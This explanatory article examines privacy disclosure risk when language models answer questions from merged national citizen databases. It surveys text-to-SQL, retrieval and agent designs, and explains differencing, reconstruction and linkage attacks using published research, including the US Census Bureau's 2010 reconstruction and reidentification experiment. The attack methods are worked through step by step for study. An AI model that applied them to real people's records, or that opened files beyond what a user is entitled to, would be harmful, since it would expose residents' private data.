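# Disclosure risk when language models answer questions over unified national citizen databases

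## What is a language model grounded in a national citizen database?

In February 2025 Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, proposed that governments move all the data they hold about their countries into a single database and let an AI model answer questions from it. He was speaking with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Ellison complained that national data sits in "3,000 databases" instead of one. In *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to 'unify all the national data'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes his proposal to unify everything "and then ask whatever question you like".

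The health data Ellison wanted to unify included diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomes, according to a World Governments Summit press release, *National data must be unified in sovereign data centres* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) adds data on agriculture, infrastructure, procurement and borders. Ellison expected earlier diagnoses, cheaper services and less fraud. To protect privacy, he proposed keeping the data in secure data centres inside each country. This guards against foreign governments and hackers, but a system working as designed could still reveal one person's private information to another, such as a neighbour's diagnosis to someone who types the right question.

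Ellison wanted the data to be "easily consumable by the AI model". This could mean training a model on the records, which would leave traces of them in the model's internal numbers. It could also mean building a grounded model, which answers by looking things up in a data source instead of relying only on its training. "Ask whatever question you like" fits the second reading better. That reading is also more plausible because people move, marry and change jobs every day, so a model trained on their records would soon be out of date.

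### What the database holds and how the records join

A merged database contains person-level records from several government bodies, linked so that a user can read one person's entries together. The data already exist. Badger and Frenkel's *Trump Wants to Merge Government Data* lists 314 things that the US government might know about a person, spread over disconnected systems at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration, the Department of Education and elsewhere. Statisticians call such data microdata, meaning data with one record per person, household or business. The merged version can be pictured as a very wide table, with a row for each resident and columns from every agency, though in practice it is many tables that share a key.

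The database is useful because it combines each person's records from different agencies. With tax and health records linked, a ministry can find out whether people who lost their jobs in March were filling more prescriptions by June, which neither agency could work out alone. Combining the records also means that each row gives a detailed account of one person's life.

Where every agency files people under the same number, software can easily join the records by looking up that number in each system. Where agencies lack a common number, or a clerk has mistyped it, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. The standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, uses two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person,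 and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. The software links pairs that score above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one, and a clerk reviews the rest.

Suppose that births are spread evenly over 80 years, which gives 29,200 possible birth dates. Two strangers then share a birth date about once in 29,200 pairs, and with *m* at 0.95, agreement on birth date adds nearly 15 points. Agreement on a surname that one person in a hundred has adds between six and seven. In a country of 300 million people, roughly 10,000 share any given birth date. About a hundred of those also have the surname, and if one in fifty of them has the same first name too, that leaves two people whom name and birth date alone cannot distinguish.

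Mistakes of this kind have already come up in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed a deal to pass taxpayers' details to immigration officers, partly because it expected "record linkage errors" to lead to mistaken enforcement against taxpayers, the news site FedScoop reported. A grounded model inherits every such error. If the database has given one woman another woman's immigration status, the model will report it as fluently as a correct answer.

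### Three ways to connect the model

A user might ask how many residents of postcode 4021 claim disability benefit, or whether a resident they name claims it. Developers have three main ways to get such answers from a database, and these differ most in how much personal data reaches the model.

**Text-to-SQL** turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. The software first gives the model the question together with the schema, which is the list of the database's tables and columns. The model then writes a query in SQL, the standard query language. For the count, it might be:

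`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM residents WHERE postcode = '4021' AND disability_benefit = 'yes'`

The database engine runs the query and returns a number. The software then either shows the number to the user or passes it to the model to put into a sentence.

In the strictest version, the model receives only the question and the schema, so the only personal data in its prompt is whatever the user typed. Developers often add a few sample rows to show whether a column records "yes", "Y" or "1". Unless somebody makes those rows up, they contain real people's data. If the query result goes back to the model for phrasing, the model receives that as well. The result is a single number for the count, but for the named resident it is her benefit status. The query that fetches her status looks much like the count query, with a name and birth date in place of the postcode. Text-to-SQL itself has no means of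 distinguishing the two, and the database engine runs any query its permissions allow.

**Retrieval** gives the model records along with the question. Before any questions arrive, software splits the records into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, perhaps ten or twenty, and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses the prompt to write an answer.

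With retrieval, the model receives whole records. A question about a woman's disability benefit may bring her address, her caseworker's notes and her daughter's name into the prompt because they are in the same passage. The search may also retrieve the records of a different woman with a similar name. Retrieval works well for letters and case notes, which SQL handles badly, but it works poorly for counting. If 3,000 people in the postcode claim the benefit and the prompt contains records for twenty of them, the model has no basis for giving a total, though it may still give one.

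**An agent** is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task. The software gives the model the question and a description of each tool, such as one that runs queries, one that searches documents, and one that opens a person's file. The model chooses a tool and writes a request. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

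An official might ask an agent why disability claims went up in one district. The agent counts claims by month and finds a jump in March. It lists the people who first claimed that month, opens a dozen of their files, finds the same former employer in most of them, and reports that a factory closed. The answer names nobody, but the model has processed a dozen people's files, and any log that keeps its working text will contain what it read. An agent's access is limited by the permissions of the account it uses. If that account can open every file in the country, anyone who can get the agent to open files for them can see any of those files too.

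### Who asks, and about whom

The two sample questions illustrate two kinds of question. The answer to a question about a group is a statistic, such as a count, share or average, while the answer to a question about a named person is a fact in that person's record. The distinction matters because census offices developed their privacy methods for questions about groups, where a slightly inaccurate answer is still useful. An official who has to decide whether an applicant has turned 67 needs an accurate answer, and disclosing that answer to anyone without a right to it is itself the harm.

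Who is asking matters as much. Officials often have a lawful reason to open one person's file but not another's. Approved analysts, such as researchers vetted by a statistics office, mostly want to know about groups. They may need microdata for this, but they rarely need names. Members of the public have a fair claim to statistics about their country and to their own records, but normally not to anyone else's. Ellison's "whatever question you like" covers every combination of asker and question, and the reports of the talk do not record him saying who "you" was.

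### What counts as a disclosure

Removing names from microdata does not make it anonymous. A quasi-identifier is a fact, such as age or postcode, that does not name a person but helps to single one out. A few together are often enough to identify someone. For example, a district may have many vets and many 47-year-olds but only one 47-year-old vet. Specialists distinguish three things that can go wrong.

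- **Identity disclosure** happens when someone attaches a name to a record. A reader who recognises the vet in a nameless file now has everything else in her row.
- **Attribute disclosure** happens when someone learns a fact about a person, with or without finding the record. If a table shows that all nine men aged 60 to 64 in a village claim disability benefit, anyone who knows a man of that age there knows that he claims it.
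- **Inferential disclosure** happens when statistics allow a confident guess. If nine in ten former workers at a certain mine have lung disease, a stranger can guess the health of any former miner, including one whose record was never in the data.

Every useful statistic supports some inference about somebody, so a statistical office that promised to prevent all such inference could publish nothing useful. How much inference should count as a breach is therefore contentious, and it is one of the issues in the dispute over the 2020 US Census.

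Records in a merged database already carry names or identification numbers, so identity disclosure is hardly a separate event there. The danger lies in what is released from the database. Statistics offices control releases with methods known collectively as disclosure avoidance, which fall into a few families. Suppression withholds some values or answers, such as every count below ten. Coarsening gives less detail, such as an age band in place of a birth date. Noise infusion randomly changes data or statistics before release, so a true count of 7 might appear as 9. Differential privacy is a form of noise infusion that sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the released results.

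### What exists now

Some countries have had the database part of Ellison's idea for decades. Denmark set up its Central Person Register in 1968 and gives every resident a ten-digit number, which the tax office, the health service and most other public bodies use. The links are good enough that Denmark replaced its census questionnaire with registers in 1981. Statistics Denmark also lets approved researchers analyze linked microdata on its own servers, with the identity numbers replaced. In Estonia, each agency keeps its own database, and since 2001 an exchange layer called X-Road has carried requests between them. One person's records can therefore be combined without pooling all the data, so a language model connected to X-Road would pose much the same disclosure risk as one connected to a central database.

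The United States has no such register but is now quickly joining its records. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), signed by President Trump on 20 March, directed agency heads to give officials designated by the president or by the agency heads "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, in order to find waste, fraud and abuse. It authorised both the sharing and the "consolidation" of those records, gave agencies 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that stood in the way, and claimed "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money. The directives on access apply only as far as the law allows. The order does not mention AI or call for a single database. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, by two EFF writers (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025), described the goal as one searchable, "or perhaps AI-queryable", super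 database, which raises AI querying only as a possibility. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, granted that sharing federal data can bring benefits, but warned that a consolidated store would widen surveillance under later presidents of either party.

The federal government then combined databases piecemeal. Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, call the process chaotic and divide it into three waves. The first began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that sought access to dozens of agencies' systems. The Supreme Court allowed it to access Social Security data in June 2025. The second wave was data sharing with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had agreed with the Internal Revenue Service in April 2025 to exchange taxpayers' names and addresses. One federal judge refused to block that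 agreement in May 2025, another court paused it in November, and on 5 February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts stayed the sharing and barred immigration officials from using the data, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Department of Government Efficiency*. In the third wave, officials have been checking voter rolls against SAVE, a federal system for verifying citizenship. Schwartz and Trujillo consider all of this unlawful, while the administration defends it as a way to catch fraud and overpayments.

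Officials can already search joined records without a language model. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) reports that Palantir's Gotham platform combines files from different agencies into profiles that investigators can search by details as specific as a tattoo, and that it does in hours what used to take weeks.

The federal government's best-known chatbot does not draw on such files. America.gov opened on 29 September 2026 and answers questions about passports, benefits and the like. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that it runs on Grok and Gemini, needs no account, and draws its answers from about 29,000 official government websites. It is therefore a grounded model, but its sources are public, so a lookup has no private record to reveal. Users can still supply personal data themselves. *The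 US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that they can upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means, but in that case they have chosen to share it.

That separation may narrow. In the next phase, users will sign in through Login.gov, the federal identity service, to reach services such as Medicare and Social Security, and online passport applications were due to start in December 2026, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). The agencies are to keep running those services behind the chatbot. The order behind the site also includes a promise not to create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a blog post, points out that this promise covers records but not the shared login, so files can stay with each agency while one credential opens them all.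 Estonia's exchange is an advanced example of this arrangement. The published plans do not make clear whether the chatbot itself will read a signed-in user's file or only pass the user along to the agency that holds it.

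## How can answers about groups reveal one person?

Suppose a government's grounded model answers questions only about groups. It will give the number of disability claimants in a postcode but refuses questions about a named resident. A patient user can still get facts about individuals from those counts by subtracting one answer from another (differencing), solving many answers as simultaneous equations (reconstruction), or matching nameless records to a list of names (linkage). Specialists call such a user an attacker or intruder, even if the user has little motive. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British official statisticians, counts as intruders both a journalist looking for a story and a colleague who happens to recognise somebody in a table.

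### Differencing

Take a district with only one 47-year-old vet, and ask two questions about it.

- How many residents claim disability benefit? The answer is 312.
- How many residents claim it, leaving out 47-year-old vets? The answer is 311.

Each answer describes hundreds of people, but the two groups differ only by the vet, so the difference between the answers shows that she claims the benefit. If both answers had been 312, the user would have learned that she does not. The same subtraction works on sums of money. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), imagine an engineering department with one female professor, whose salary is the total for all professors minus the total for the men.

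A system that refuses to report on small groups can still reveal their statistics, because users can work them out from answers about larger groups. If the system will not count people who are both *A* and *B*, a user can ask for the count of *A* and subtract the count of people who are *A* but not *B*. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that users can almost always work out the withheld statistics of small groups with questions roughly like these.

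Differencing can also happen by accident. The Government Analysis Function warns that if one table groups children aged 0 to 4 and another groups those aged 0 to 5, subtracting one from the other gives the figures for 5-year-olds. Similarly, if two sets of district boundaries almost coincide, subtracting their figures exposes the people who live in the area between them. When agencies update a merged database daily, a user can also ask the same question about a street on Monday and on Friday. If one household moved into the street between those days, the difference between the answers describes that household. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists a real differencing attack on the Israeli census, which Ziv described in 2013.

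Users who type their own questions choose which groups to ask about, so they can pick two groups that differ only by the person they want to learn about. A statistics office that publishes tables can check for such pairs beforehand, because it chooses the groups in advance.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction does not need two groups that differ by one person. For example, a block might have six residents whose sex, rough age and housing any neighbour would know.

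| Resident | Sex | Age | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | woman | under 50 | rents |
| Bea | woman | under 50 | owns |
| Cleo | woman | 50 or over | owns |
| Dan | man | under 50 | rents |
| Ed | man | 50 or over | rents |
| Finn | man | 50 or over | owns |

The neighbour does not know who claims disability benefit. Let *A* be 1 if Ada claims it and 0 if not, with variables for the other five people defined the same way. Before any statistics are published, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Each published count is an equation that rules some of them out.

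| Published count | Equation | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents claim | *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* + *E* + *F* = 3 | 20 |
| Two of the three women claim | *A* + *B* + *C* = 2 | 9 |
| One of the three under-50s claims | *A* + *B* + *D* = 1 | 4 |
| Two of the three renters claim | *A* + *D* + *E* = 2 | 1 |

Together, the four counts show that only Ada, Cleo and Ed claim the benefit. Cleo and Dan lose their privacy earlier, because the neighbour can work out their status from the first three counts. Two women claim, but they cannot be Ada and Bea, because only one person under 50 claims. Cleo must therefore claim, along with either Ada or Bea. Whichever of those two claims is the one claimant under 50, so Dan does not claim. Four possibilities remain at that point, but Cleo claims in all four and Dan in none.

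Every group here has at least three members. An office that also hid all counts of one or two would have withheld three of these four figures. In a block of sixty people, most counts would be large enough to publish, but the attacker would need more of them. Totals for businesses carry the same risk. *An American privacy emergency* (2026), by Dwork and six co-signers, shows how to recover the exact staff numbers of four invented companies from four totals, each covering at least two companies. A larger system of equations would be impractical to solve by hand, but software can solve it. The US Census Bureau's own staff used software to rebuild records from the 2010 Census tables.

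### How much error stops it?

An office might make every answer slightly wrong to stop people from solving the equations. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the answers have to be. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains Dinur and Nissim's two main results.

The setting is the six-person block on a larger scale. A database holds *n* people, and each has a secret bit *sᵢ*, which is 1 if person *i* claims the benefit and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses a subset *S* of the people and asks how many of them claim. The true answer is Σ *sᵢ*, added up over everyone in *S*. The system returns a number *a* that may be wrong by up to *E*:

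|*a* − Σ *sᵢ*| ≤ *E*

Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible subset. The attacker then picks any list of guessed bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. This list can be wrong about at most 4*E* people. The claimants whom it wrongly marks as non-claimants form a subset, so the attacker asked about them. The true count for that subset is its full size, and the guessed count is zero. The system's answer is within *E* of both, so the subset has at most 2*E* members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2*E* non-claimants as claimants. If every answer is wrong by up to 5% of the population, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the people right.

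Nobody could carry this out on a large group, since 100 people have more than 10³⁰ subsets. The second result needs far fewer questions. If the attacker asks about a number of random subsets proportional to *n*, and every answer is within *E* of the truth, then with high probability the attacker recovers

all but O(*E*²) of the *n* bits,

where O(*E*²) means at most some constant times *E*². When *E* is well below √*n*, *E*² is well below *n*, so the attacker recovers nearly everyone.

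The square root appears because errors mostly cancel. Suppose a guess is wrong about *k* people. A random subset contains about half of them. Some of these mistakes raise the count and others lower it, typically leaving a gap of around √*k*. If that gap is much larger than *E*, some answer will contradict the guess, so √*k* is at most roughly *E* for any guess that fits all the answers. The attacker can use a standard method called linear programming instead of testing guesses one by one. It finds fractions between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers, and the attacker rounds each to the nearer whole number.

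In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a version of the attack that uses specially chosen subsets instead of random ones, and for which the constant is known. It takes 2*n* questions for a database of *n* people and, if every answer is within *E* of the truth, gets at most about 16*E*² people wrong. In a town of 10,000, an attacker who asked 20,000 such questions and received answers within 5 of the truth would be wrong about roughly 400 residents at most.

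The theorem applies only if the attacker knows enough about everyone to work out who belongs to each group, the system answers about as many questions as there are people, and the groups overlap irregularly enough. According to Cohen and colleagues, groups of people who share several traits, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, can meet the last condition. Separate age bands do not, and an office can protect their counts with much smaller errors. Attacking a whole country of 340 million would take about 340 million questions, but an attacker can target a subset, such as one extended family or one street. For a street of 100 people, *n* is 100 and √*n* is only 10, so the errors must also be smaller for the attack to work.

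*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes another condition, that the errors never exceed a fixed limit, and cautions that the theory does not show that every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The caution is right, since the theorem guarantees only that most of the bits can be recovered under stated conditions. The fixed limit matters less, because later researchers proved that an efficient attack still works if only three-quarters of the answers are accurate and the rest are wrong by any amount. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018), Cohen and Nissim simulated an attack of this later kind on 100 people. Average accuracy fell below 99% only when the typical error reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. In their experiments, a laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds.

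Errors above √*n* do not guarantee privacy. An office could publish the complete records of a random half of the population and nothing about the rest. Statistics estimated from that half would be off by roughly √*n*, and nobody could reconstruct the missing records, but half the country would have no privacy. Some attacks reveal only whether a person is in a dataset, without reconstructing any records. Dwork and colleagues describe how researchers in 2008 used a person's DNA and the published gene frequencies of a medical study to tell whether that person had taken part. Everyone is in a national database, so being in it reveals nothing, but being in a smaller group, such as the patients of an abortion clinic, is as sensitive as any diagnosis.

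### Linkage

The neighbour in the six-person example already knew the residents. A stranger who solved the same equations would learn only that a woman under 50 who rents her home claims the benefit. To find out who she is, the stranger would need a list with names. According to *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, the attacker first reconstructs records without names, then matches them to outside data on named people, and so learns whatever the outside data lacked.

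Linkage works just as well on microdata that an agency has released without names. Suppose a health file contains a row for a woman born on 14 March 1979 in postcode 4021, with a diagnosis of depression. The voter roll lists names, birth dates and addresses, and it shows only one woman in that postcode with that birth date. If the roll is complete, the diagnosis is hers.

Such a match is likely even in a postcode of 8,000 people. Two sexes and the 29,200 birth dates from the record-matching example make 58,400 combinations, so about 87% of residents share their combination of sex and birth date with nobody else in the postcode.

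The same arithmetic applies to a whole country. A yes/no fact that is true of half the population halves the number of people who fit a description, and halving 340 million people 29 times leaves less than one person. In principle, 29 yes/no facts are enough to single out anyone in the United States, provided that they are independent and evenly split. However, if the facts are distributed at random, only about 53% of people have a unique combination of 29 answers. Seven more facts raise that to over 99%.

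Real facts are correlated and unevenly split. Someone who draws a state pension is almost certainly over 60, so anyone who knows about the pension learns little more from the age band. Twenty-nine real columns may therefore identify people no better than ten or fifteen ideal ones. This protects people with ordinary combinations of facts, because many others share them, but it does little for unusual people. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of the population counts for log₂(1/*p*) ideal yes/no facts. If one person in 10,000 is a vet, being a vet counts for about 13 ideal facts, while not being a vet counts for almost none. The vet's postcode counts for another 15, which brings the total close to the 28.3 needed.

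Data from Denning and Schlorer show how much this unevenness matters. If attributes were independent and evenly spread, the share of people who are alone in their cell of a table would be about e^(−*k*), where *k* is the average number of people per cell. With 17 people per cell, that is about one person in 24 million. Across 27 real databases, they found a risk of about one in a hundred at the same average. The risk was higher because real populations crowd into some cells and leave a few people alone in others.

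### Why merging makes it worse

A benefits office may hold a dozen facts about a claimant, which can be too few to single out most people. A merged database adds facts from the tax office, the health service, the schools and the border agency. Each added fact divides the population into smaller groups, and facts from different agencies tend to be less closely related than facts from the same one.

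Releases that are safe separately can also reveal a person when combined. The Government Analysis Function gives an example with an invented dataset in its guidance on administrative data, which are records that agencies collect in the course of their work. One release from the dataset covers sex, ethnic group, country of birth, age, number of children and education. Another covers sexual orientation, occupation, religion, number of children and education. Neither may contain enough information to identify anyone. But both include number of children and education, so an attacker can use an unusual combination of those two to link one person's sex, age and ethnic group to their religion and sexual orientation. According to the guidance, this may work for only one person or a few, and they may be the most vulnerable people in the data.

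Adding an agency's records also increases the number of people who know facts that could identify someone in the database. An employer knows an employee's salary and start date, a school knows the children's birth dates, and a former husband knows when the divorce happened. None of these facts would have helped anyone find a particular patient while the database held only health records. Once tax and family records join it, each fact becomes a quasi-identifier that somebody can match. A salary still needs protecting from the neighbours, but a payroll clerk who already knows it can use it to find the employee's diagnosis.

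Residents also can't rely on the chance that they are missing from the data. An attacker who finds a match in a 1% survey can't be sure it is the right person, because the target could be someone similar outside the survey. The Government Analysis Function points out that administrative data cover most of the people eligible to be in them, so an attacker can assume that the target is there. Merging the data into a national database removes most of the remaining doubt about whether the target is included.

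### Disclosure and inference

Inferential disclosure, such as guessing that a former miner has lung disease, does not depend on the person's own record. Dwork and colleagues use the link between smoking and cancer as their example, and call this kind of inference "The Attack that Isn't" because finding general patterns is the purpose of statistics.

Deleting the person's record and asking the same questions again can distinguish such a guess from a disclosure that depends on the record. If the attacker would have learned just as much without the record, the knowledge came from a general pattern. Without the vet's record, both counts in the differencing example would be 311, and the attacker would learn nothing about her from them. Reconstruction also depends on the records themselves, since it would recover the secret bits even if each had been set by a coin toss, which no general pattern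 could predict.

In 2021 Kenny and colleagues tested whether the noise planned for the 2020 Census would stop people from predicting a voter's race from surname and address. Using the records of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, they found that predictions based on the noisy data were about as accurate as those based on the 2010 data. They concluded that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied that this result was a success. The prediction depends on how common a surname is in each ethnic group and on who lives in an area. It changes if the voter moves, so it does not reveal what she wrote on her census form.

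The reply correctly describes what noise can do, but official practice sometimes defines disclosure more broadly. The Government Analysis Function treats a fact that someone can infer with high confidence as a disclosure, and the person concerned may well agree. The deletion test is also less clear-cut in small groups. In the village where all nine men aged 60 to 64 claim disability benefit, deleting one man's record leaves eight claimants out of eight. A neighbour could still make a very good guess that the ninth man claims, but would need the answer to include his record to be certain.

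Suppression, coarsening and noise can limit only what an attacker learns from the records themselves. Deleting one former miner's file does not stop an insurer from guessing his health from his old workmates' health. To protect him from this, a government would have to keep the pattern of illness among the miners secret, even from their doctors, or forbid insurers to act on it.

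## Could outsiders rebuild people's records from the 2010 Census?

The US Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables and rebuilt a record for each of the 308.7 million people they covered. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in full in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. All of them worked for the Bureau or its contractors at the time, and Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist. Each rebuilt record gives sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block, which is the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, and some had only one resident.

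### How swapping protected the tables

The Bureau's main protection in 2010 was record swapping, which meant exchanging the locations of similar households before making its tables. Suppose the only Asian family on a block has two adults and one child. The Bureau finds a nearby family with the same number of adults and children and exchanges the two families' locations in its file. Each block keeps the right number of adults and children, but the tables now show the Asian family on the wrong block. A reader who sees one Asian family in a table therefore can't be sure that it lives on that block. The Bureau relied on this doubt, and its documentation told users not to assume that a count of one or two revealed anything about a specific person.

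Swapping is a form of noise infusion. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance*, the Bureau began adding noise to the collected data with the 1990 Census. In 2010 it concentrated its swaps on small blocks, where people stand out most. Nationwide, 96.4% of the records in the swapped file still agreed with the original responses on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. The share was only 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with 99.3% in blocks with 1,000 or more.

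The Bureau was much stricter about releasing individual records than about releasing tables. Its 2010 sample of records without names covered a tenth of the population, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents, and did not separately show any group with fewer than 10,000 members nationally. The tables came from the same swapped file but covered everybody, down to blocks with a single resident. Anyone who could turn the tables back into records would have a file that the Bureau could not release under its own rules.

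### Solving for the records

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census in 180 sets of tables. The attack used 34 of those sets, which contain about 5 billion independent statistics for populated areas, or roughly 16 per resident. Most of the tables give counts by sex, age, race or ethnicity for each block. Others give exact ages, but only for census tracts, which are groups of blocks.

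In the smallest blocks, a reader can rebuild a person's record without software by combining a few tables. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had only one resident. One table shows that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, of whom 12 were Black, four were white and none was Hispanic. A table of the white residents shows one man aged 67 to 69, one woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. The block had only one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows his name, address and age can learn his recorded race from the table. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for this block.

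Abowd and colleagues wrote the problem for the whole country as a set of integer programs, which are systems of equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Each possible kind of record, such as a Black non-Hispanic woman aged 33, has a variable for the number of such people on a block. Each published statistic supplies an equation, as in the six-person example. The team used commercial software to search for whole numbers that satisfied every equation, and kept the first solution found.

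Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females on each block in 38 age bands. The bands are single years up to age 21 and mostly two to five years wide after that. The solver could therefore be wrong only about a person's race and ethnicity and their exact age within a band.

The team measured the possible error in the rebuilt records by calculating how many could differ between any two solutions that fit the tables. In 70% of populated blocks, no records could differ because only one solution fit. Most of these blocks were small, so they held only 31% of the population, or 97.2 million people. They included more than 99% of people in blocks with fewer than ten residents, 72% of people in blocks with 10 to 49, and 11% of people in blocks with 100 to 249. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could list the wrong race or ethnicity.

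An outsider can do this calculation with public data alone, and so can know which blocks are exactly right. Here, "exactly right" means that the records, with age grouped into bands, match the swapped file, which differs slightly from what people wrote on their forms. With age in bands, 95.2% of all the rebuilt records agreed with the swapped file and 91.9% with the original responses. The attack got the exact age and everything else right for only 48.5% of people.

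### Attaching names

The rebuilt records had no names, so the team took names from files that four marketing-data companies had sold to the Bureau between 2009 and 2011. The files also listed addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each rebuilt record, the software looked for a listed person with the same block, sex and age and, when it found one, copied the record's race and ethnicity to that person. It used each record and each listed person only once. The team then checked the results against the confidential responses, which an outsider could not do.

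The software made 166.1 million matches, and 68.5 million of them (41%) attached the right race and ethnicity to the right person. The commercial files caused a large part of the errors, because only 37% of their entries agreed with the census on who lived on which block and on that person's sex and age band.

The team repeated the test with a list from the census itself to imitate a better-informed attacker. The list gave the identity, block, sex and age of 276 million people but not their race or ethnicity. The test produced 267.8 million matches, of which 208.5 million (78%) were correct.

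The Bureau's earlier figures were lower. In 2019 it reported 52 million correct matches using the commercial files, or 17% of the population. Its later worst case, which used names and addresses from the census, had about 180 million, or 58%, according to a blog post on the dispute, *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). The two rates differ mainly because the attacker in the worst case had a far more accurate list. The 2023 counts are higher than both because the team had refined its methods. The percentages also have different bases, since 208.5 million is 76% of the people on the attacker's list but 68% of the population.

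### How much would guessing achieve?

Abowd called the earlier results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper disagreed in a 2022 article, comparing the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group because the Bureau had not worked out how many matches would occur by chance. They simulated random records and concluded that chance would produce most of the reported matches.

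For example, suppose a block has 100 residents, spread evenly over two sexes and 80 ages. An invented person with a random sex and age has about a 47% chance of matching at least one resident on both. Abowd and colleagues fairly object that Ruggles and Van Riper let many invented people match the same resident. But even if each resident can be matched only once, about 37 of 100 invented people still match a resident.

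The argument about age and sex matters less now that the team has shown that the tables fix the number of people of each sex and age band on every block, so an attacker doesn't need to guess those numbers. But an attacker might guess race and ethnicity, because neighbours often share them. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* tested a very simple guess on real 2010 data, giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block, and found that it did about as well as the Bureau's attack.

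The 2023 experiment includes this comparison and also tests a second kind of guess, which picks each answer at random in proportion to how common it is on the block. The table gives the share of matches that were right.

| People matched | Attacker's list | Rebuilt records | Most common answer | Random guess in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Census | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
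| Most exposed group | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed group | Census | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the population as a whole. Guessing the most common answer was more accurate than the reconstruction with the commercial files, and only slightly less accurate with the better list. The totals of 52 million, 180 million or 208.5 million "re-identified" people are therefore poor measures of lost privacy. Most of those people are the same race as their neighbours, so an attacker could have guessed their race even if they had never filled in the form.

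The rebuilt records reveal far more than guessing does about people whose race or ethnicity differed from most of their neighbours'. The most exposed group in the table is people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived on a block where only one set of records fits the tables. Guessing the most common answer is nearly always wrong for them, but the rebuilt records were right for 19 out of 20 of those matched. One person in Montana had reported four races and lived on a block of 15 people. Guessing in proportion to the state's population would have produced that answer about once in a million tries.

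This result passes the deletion test because the tables would contain no record for the attacker to find if these people had not answered the census. Jarmin and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the Bureau, made the same distinction between disclosure and inference in their reply to other critics.

The abstract of the 2023 report gives the number of people exposed in this way as 3.4 million, which is too high. With the census list, the group had 3.36 million members. The attack matched 2.42 million of them and was correct for 2.30 million, which is 95% of those matched and 68% of the whole group. With the commercial files, which an attacker could have bought, it was correct for 560,000 people. The team also used the confidential responses to decide who belonged to the group. An outsider would have to use the swapped data for this, and might be right more or less often.

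The 946,000 people whom the attack could not match are evidence that swapping gave some protection. The tables for their blocks showed nobody of their sex and age band, largely because the Bureau had moved their household's record elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues call this effect marginal, and it was for the population as a whole, but it hid 28% of the people who most needed protection.

More swapping would not have solved the problem without a large loss of accuracy. The team took the original 2010 responses, swapped 5% of all homes without concentrating on small blocks, and ran the attack again. The attack was right for 97% of the matched people in the most exposed group. When the team swapped half of all homes, it was still right for 78%, and most statistics were far less accurate than those the Bureau published for 2020. The noise that the Bureau adopted for 2020 reduced the figure to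 22%, about the same as a proportional random guess.

### Does it matter that other solutions exist?

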